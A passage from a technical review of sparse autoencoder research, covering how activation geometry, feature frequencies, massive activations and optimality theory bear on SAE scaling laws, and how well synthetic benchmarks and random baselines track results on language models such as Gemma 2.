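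They estimated each layer's geometry from 50,000 activations, taken from different documents than those used to measure the error. They estimated dimension by comparing each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. To estimate curvature, they first found the main directions of variation around each activation. They then measured how much more variance falls outside these directions among its 200 nearest neighbours than among its 30 nearest, a difference that would be almost zero for a flat sheet.

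Geometry changes gradually with depth, so any smooth function of depth can fit the exponents well. A harder test is to predict a block of consecutive layers from the rest, excluding the layers right next to the block. The table shows the share of variance explained, which is negative when the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
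|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Flexible curve in depth (spline) | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry predicts held-out layers clearly better than depth does. A curvature formula fitted to the 2B model explains 92% of the variance in the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B model explains 97% in the 2B model. But neighbouring layers are so similar that the 68 layers amount to far fewer independent observations, and both models belong to the same family. A flexible function of depth also leaves less than 2% of the variance unexplained, and geometry can't predict that remainder.

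In these models, unlike in the synthetic experiment, curvature is the best single predictor of the exponent. Zaher and colleagues attribute this to the floor, which flattens any fitted line that omits it. The three layers of the 2B model discussed earlier are consistent with this explanation. Their exponents differ much only when fitted without a floor, and those exponents fall as curvature rises. On this reading, curvature mostly predicts how much the floor distorts the slope, not how quickly the reducible loss falls. In the 9B model, the layer with the highest dimension has the lowest exponent when the fit includes a floor, as the synthetic results would suggest.

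The fitted floors also rank in the same order as dimension and curvature at the three layers tested in each model. If the order were random, the rankings would match in both models one time in 36. This is suggestive and the explanation is plausible, but curvature had little effect on the slope in the synthetic experiment, so that experiment doesn't confirm the explanation. Some of the apparent floor in the Gemma SAEs could also come from undertraining at the largest widths.

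### Many features or one manifold?

Michaud and colleagues explain the scaling exponent by how often different features occur and how well each can be tiled. Zaher and colleagues explain it by the shape of a single manifold, with no differences in feature frequency. They spread their synthetic points evenly over z, so their manifolds have no rare regions for a wider SAE to learn.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. Suppose activations are sums of discrete features whose strengths vary. The activations that contain a given set of 20 features then fill a flat 20-dimensional region, so the number of active features affects the measured dimension. An activation's 30 nearest neighbours may share most of its features, while its 200 nearest include some with other features, which add new directions. The extra variance would be counted as curvature even though every feature is a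 straight line. The correlation between geometry and exponent in Gemma 2 could therefore arise without any curved features.

An experimenter could check this directly on synthetic data by planting only discrete features, varying the frequency-rank exponent s while keeping the average number of active features fixed, and running the same geometric estimates on the activations. If the measured curvature changed with s and predicted the loss exponent, the Gemma result would be no evidence against the frequency account. If the loss exponent changed with s while the measured geometry stayed the same, geometry alone could not explain scaling.

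A second dataset could combine manifolds with a long tail of rare discrete features, and vary s and the manifolds' dimension separately. The allocation theory predicts that the loss exponent is the smaller of α and β, so changing the manifolds' dimension should barely affect the exponent when α is much smaller, and changing s should barely affect it when β is much smaller. If a layer's geometry sets the exponent instead, dimension should matter in both cases. Hollow spheres and shells should behave differently in ReLU SAEs, since only the spheres should keep using latents that would otherwise go to the rare features.

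The distribution of the remaining error across samples would also help identify its cause. If a wide SAE is still missing rare features, its error should be concentrated in the samples that contain them. If it is approximating one evenly sampled manifold too coarsely, the error should be spread over nearly all samples.

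## How well do the toys stand in for language-model activations?

Results on synthetic data carry over to language models only as far as the planted features resemble real ones. Researchers have used SAEs trained on real models to estimate how often real features occur and what shape they have, but the frequency estimates disagree widely and there is little evidence about shape.

### How often features occur

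Michaud and colleagues counted how often each latent fires in some of the Gemma Scope SAEs and ranked the latents by frequency. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000.

They conclude that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents and features corresponded one to one. This appears to be a mistake. Their model has p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), so the slope should equal −(1+α), and the measured slopes give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 would need slopes between −1.5 and −1.7.

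The two readings have opposite implications. In the allocation theory, the loss exponent is the smaller of α and β, so if α is at least 0.5, a measured loss exponent near 0.18 must be β. That would put SAEs in the regime where common manifolds take most of the latents.

If α is negative, manifolds take few latents away from discrete features. In the earlier example of one common manifold with β = 0.1 among discrete features, the manifold takes about 890,000 of an SAE's million latents when α = 0.5. When α = −0.26, it takes only about 1,300, provided there are enough discrete features to use the rest.

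But a negative α is hard to reconcile with the measured loss curves. It means s is below 1, so the discrete theory predicts a curve that gets steeper as the number of latents approaches the total number of features. With s = 0.74, the slope would be 0.18 when there are about 31 features per latent, and 0.76 for an SAE ten times as wide. The curves Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4 flatten instead, which is why their fits needed a positive floor. So either feature frequencies fall faster beyond rank 10,000, or latent counts estimate them poorly, or the discrete theory is wrong.

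We have good reasons to distrust the counts. Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption, latents for combinations of features, and tiling could distort them. For example, a manifold tiled with 1,000 equal patches would contribute 1,000 latents with the same frequency, which would flatten the curve. The two slopes also differ. If SAEs learned one latent per feature, in order of frequency, two SAEs for the same layer would share their first 10,000 latents and have the same slope over those ranks.

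Other estimates rest on two looser analogies. For the first, Michaud and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data, and that frequency roughly follows Zipf's law (s near 1). The second is the analogy with language model scaling laws described earlier.

| Basis for the estimate | s | α |
|---|---|---|
| Latent frequencies, 32,000 latents | 0.57 | −0.43 |
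| Latent frequencies, 16,000 latents | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Zipf's law for concepts | about 1 | about 0 |
| Language model scaling laws | 1.07 or 1.34 | 0.07 or 0.34 |
| Stated by Michaud and colleagues | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

This range covers every regime of the theory. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set s = 0.5 in SynthSAEBench, close to the values from latent counts, while the scaling theories need values above 1, which are closer to the language model exponents. We therefore can't assume that a synthetic test at a single value of s represents language models.

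### Signs of tiling in real SAEs

If an SAE covers a manifold with many latents, neighbouring latents should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this by finding each latent's most similar neighbour. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these pairs were much more similar than random directions would be, but few had a cosine similarity close to 1.

Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, with 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs were not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE began to tile some manifold during training before one latent in each pair died.

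They also trained a ReLU SAE with 7,680 latents on Inception-v1, an image classifier. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a very similar neighbour. This could equally be tiling or duplication, since the classic sparsity penalty does little to discourage duplication.

The test can also miss tiling on higher-dimensional manifolds. On a circle, 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to give neighbours a cosine of 0.97. On a sphere in eight dimensions, even 10,000 randomly placed latents would typically have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of only about 0.94, and evenly spaced ones would be further apart. The Gemma result is therefore evidence against dense tiling of curves, but it doesn't rule out an SAE using thousands of latents on a higher-dimensional manifold.

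Peng and colleagues offer some evidence for their view that apparent manifolds consist of ordinary features with correlated values. In real embeddings, small sets of SAE latents reproduced the manifolds formed by dates and by colour codes. But a small set of latents would also form the basis for a genuine manifold, so this result is consistent with both views.

### A direction that dominates the variance

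The synthetic generators leave out massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. Early layers produce them, and other tokens attend to them largely regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. SynthSAEBench has nothing comparable, and its activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5.

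If the dominant direction carries a share w of the variance, the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is

U_total = w U_dominant + (1 − w) U_rest

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U_total is close to (1 − w) U_rest and is very small even when U_rest is large. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the remaining directions unexplained.

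This doesn't necessarily affect the scaling exponent. If the error along the dominant direction is negligible at every width, the factor 1 − w shrinks the whole loss curve, including the floor, but doesn't change the slope of the reducible part.

The effect on the latents is harder to dismiss. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one latent, or with many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out, and its loss doesn't favour either. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 partly aligned latents in each model, about 1% of the live latents. On tokens with massive activations, latents with some alignment to the dominant direction took up about 63 of the 64 active slots in three of the models. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAE left the number of partly aligned latents almost unchanged, at 64. The dominant direction therefore seems to take up a roughly fixed number of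 latents as the SAE grows, unlike a manifold that takes up more.

Massive activations may also change which type of SAE works best. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs recovered planted features better than the other SAEs tested. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of GPT-2 TopK SAEs by how much removing each one hurt the model. But on average, only 6% of the top 50 had a counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start. Adding a penalty on the latents' values raised that share to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Tests on a toy without a dominant direction can't detect this weakness.

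The severity of the problem varies between models. The dominant direction carries 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 70% in Gemma 2 9B, but only 11% at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B. The most important latents in both Gemma models were highly reproducible. Preprocessing can also reduce the problem. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the total error on raw activations (each as a fraction of the corresponding variance), but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations that the SAEs were trained to reconstruct. The median ratio for the original Gemma Scope SAEs is also close to 1, so massive activations probably had little effect on scaling measurements made with those SAEs.

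One can also make real activations more like the toy data. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant component before training and added it back to the SAE's output. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error in the remaining directions by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

### Overlap, non-linear features and the number of features

Synthetic generators usually draw feature directions at random, so related features overlap no more than unrelated ones. In SAEs trained on language-model activations, related latents often point in similar directions. For example, Anthropic found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

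If the model places related features close together, random directions understate the difficulty, because the features that overlap most would also tend to fire together. But the SAE may cause some of the overlap. Peng and colleagues suggest that latents like these are mixtures, each containing some of a shared parent feature such as San Francisco. They compared latents for text beginning with particular letter pairs, such as "ap" and "ad", and found a median cosine of 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The wider SAE also had twice as many active latents, so its width may not be the reason for the lower cosine.

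Some features may not be linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list this among the limits of their benchmark, along with "unknown unknowns", meaning phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to model.

We don't know how many features a language model has, but the overlap between features grows only slowly with their number. Among M random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour is about √(2 ln M / d). In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is about 0.11 for a million directions and 0.15 for a trillion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use similar reasoning to argue that their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model of that size.

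The loss curve, however, depends heavily on the number of features. With α = 0.2 and an SAE of 65,536 latents, the discrete theory predicts a slope of 0.48 with a million features and 0.21 with a trillion. A benchmark with realistic overlap can therefore still be a poor test of scaling if its number of features is unrealistic.

### The objection to planting features at all

Every synthetic test assumes that activations are sums of sparse features. Neural representations are varied, and it is unclear whether sparse sums describe them accurately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) therefore avoids this assumption. It takes the classic loss, squared error plus a penalty on the latents' values, and derives what must be true of the best solution for any data.

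One result limits how two latents can be related. Let z_2 be the value of the second latent and m_2 its average, and define

u_2 = z_2 / m_2 − 1

This equals −1 whenever the latent is off. If the solution is optimal and the two latents' directions are at an angle θ, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values u_2 takes while the first latent is off.

Sparse, independent latents meet this condition easily, because each varies over its full range while the other is off. Nested latents don't meet it, because a "labrador" latent, for example, is always off when a "dog" latent is off. In that case u_2 can only be −1, and the condition requires cos θ = 1, which means the two latents would have to point in the same direction. An optimal SAE therefore never has a latent that fires only while another is active, so it has to split or absorb nested concepts regardless of how the model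 stores them.

A second example concerns quantities that are not sparse. Dorrell shows that when the data vary along a single line, the best solution uses one latent if the quantity is active less than half the time, and otherwise two latents with opposite directions. SAEs trained on Gemma 2 contain such opposite pairs, active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Someone who took each latent for a sparse feature would count one continuous quantity as two features.

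The objection is strongest for very wide SAEs. If two latents fire on a sample, a single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. With no limit on width, the best solution has a separate latent for each direction from the SAE's constant offset to a data point, except for points close to the offset. The planted features are then not the optimum, even on synthetic data. If 34 perpendicular features of strength 1 are active, the penalty is 34λ when each has its own latent, but only 5.8λ when one latent represents that exact combination. No SAE is wide enough for all such combinations, but splitting would never stop at the planted dictionary size.

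Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a standard SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used for training, Dorrell found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the SAE to code, to French and German Wikipedia, or to other layers. The theory thus makes a correct prediction about a real model without assuming any true features. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, for an optimum, and the derivation assumes a perfect encoder.

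This weakens a common argument for the realism of synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language model SAEs. If the training objective produces such patterns on many kinds of data, a match shows that SAEs behave similarly in both settings, but it is weak evidence that the activations have a similar structure. This objection matters much less when synthetic data is used to test SAEs themselves, because only planted features let one see whether a latent has absorbed part of another feature or reflects what the model contains.

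### How far the lower-bound argument reaches

The usual reply to complaints that synthetic data are unrealistic is the lower-bound argument described earlier. It works if the synthetic data are at least as easy as real activations in every respect that matters. They are easier in several respects, since the features are linear, the correct L0 is known, and there are no massive activations.

The toys can also be harder than language-model activations. In *Sanity Checks*, a planted feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour, more than twice what it would be with a trillion random features in Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK's failure there may therefore be due to unusually severe overlap between features, which language models may not have.

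*Sanity Checks* also argues that a more realistic setting could only make recovery harder, since three of four SAE types fail even with independent features. But in its own results, BatchTopK recovered more features with the long-tailed frequencies that the paper considers more realistic.

The argument for using synthetic activations is stronger for testing scaling theories than for comparing types of SAE, because data used to test a theory only have to meet its assumptions, even if they don't resemble a language model's activations.

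A success on synthetic data still has to be checked on real models, using predictions that don't require knowing the true features.

### Shared features in embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their recovery principle on two large embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the models' embeddings, using 90 million texts, and counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Latents that activated more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

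The direction test can't rule out tiling. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°, so a latent that covers part of a circle would easily have a match in a wider SAE that covers the circle more finely. Matching latents by when they fire is a stricter test. If a wider SAE divides a patch into four equal parts, each part's latent has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the original. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7 between latents' values, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents persisted. This is good evidence that many latents keep the same meaning as SAEs grow.

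The share is well below the 94% to 96% in the simulations, which used a stricter threshold of 0.8. Real features may be less tidy than planted ones, or the number of active latents may have been wrong for the real data. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents each on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched across collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median match was 1% and the highest was 15%. The overlap between SAEs is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities in the overall spread of the data.

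The results for nested features are the most distinctive. One Gemini latent in the smallest SAE fired on nearly all text starting with "a", including 96% of the examples starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent fired on only 24% of the "ab" examples, because separate latents fired on common letter pairs instead. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent again fired on 95% of them. The theory predicts this fall and rise. But the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on L0 may be its main cause.

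The parent's return seems to contradict Dorrell's conclusion that a parent and its child can't coexist in an optimal SAE. The results differ because Dorrell analyses a loss with a penalty that always falls when one active latent replaces two, while a TopK SAE gains nothing from that replacement once k is large enough. Whether splitting continues forever may therefore depend more on the type of SAE than on the features.

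These tests support the recovery principle, but they don't measure a frequency exponent or a loss exponent. Embedding models also produce one vector for a whole text, while most SAE research studies a model's state at each token. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test.

### Trained SAEs and random baselines

*Sanity Checks* takes a more sceptical approach to real models. If high scores show that an SAE has found the model's features, an SAE with random parts should score much worse. The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, and they compare ordinary training with three restricted versions:

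- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction is at least 0.8.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs each latent responds to, though training still sets the threshold.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
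|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent for a concept (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Targeted editing of facts (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (L0 of 160) |

In a further test, one language model described latents and another used the descriptions to predict when the latents fire. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

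The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests, because training can turn its latents a long way towards real features, though not far enough to pass a recovery threshold of 0.8. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random start, and the best match by chance would have a cosine of only about 0.1.

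The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and trained SAEs clearly beat it on reconstruction and on editing facts, so they do learn something about the structure of activations. But the frozen decoder did just as well on the concept test, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any broad concept by chance. *Sanity Checks* presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the numbers support that narrower claim.

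### Do benchmark scores follow the planted features?

Synthetic data can also show which language model benchmarks deserve trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, of five types and at seven values of L0. It compares their true quality with their scores on synthetic versions of three standard tests:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on a few latents.
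- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most closely tied to one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work.
- Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier and checks how much of the bias disappears when the responsible latents are removed.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC. The two columns are for the smallest and largest number of latents each test used or removed (1 and 16 for probing, 10 and 500 for the others).

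| Test | Fewest latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.64 |

These rows cover features the SAEs should have room to learn. Targeted probe perturbation correlated better with MCC on features too rare for the SAEs to represent, which suggests it responds to mixing between features. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect SAE built from the planted features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even when the metric removed only ten latents.

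The lower-bound argument held in this case, because the two removal tests that failed on planted features also failed on a language model. On Gemma 2 2B, when the tests removed 500 latents, their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Sparse probing tracked the planted features best, but this result is harder to extend to language models because frozen random decoders matched trained SAEs on the same test in Gemma 2 2B. The synthetic SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so chance matches were less of a problem, and their target concepts were built directly from planted features. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable benchmark on real SAEs, but *Sanity Checks* did not use it, so nobody has shown whether it would distinguish trained SAEs from random ones.

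Noise also limits what one can confirm on real models. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each trained from three random starts, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If a change to an SAE slightly improves the recovery of planted features, current benchmarks often can't show whether it also helps on language models.
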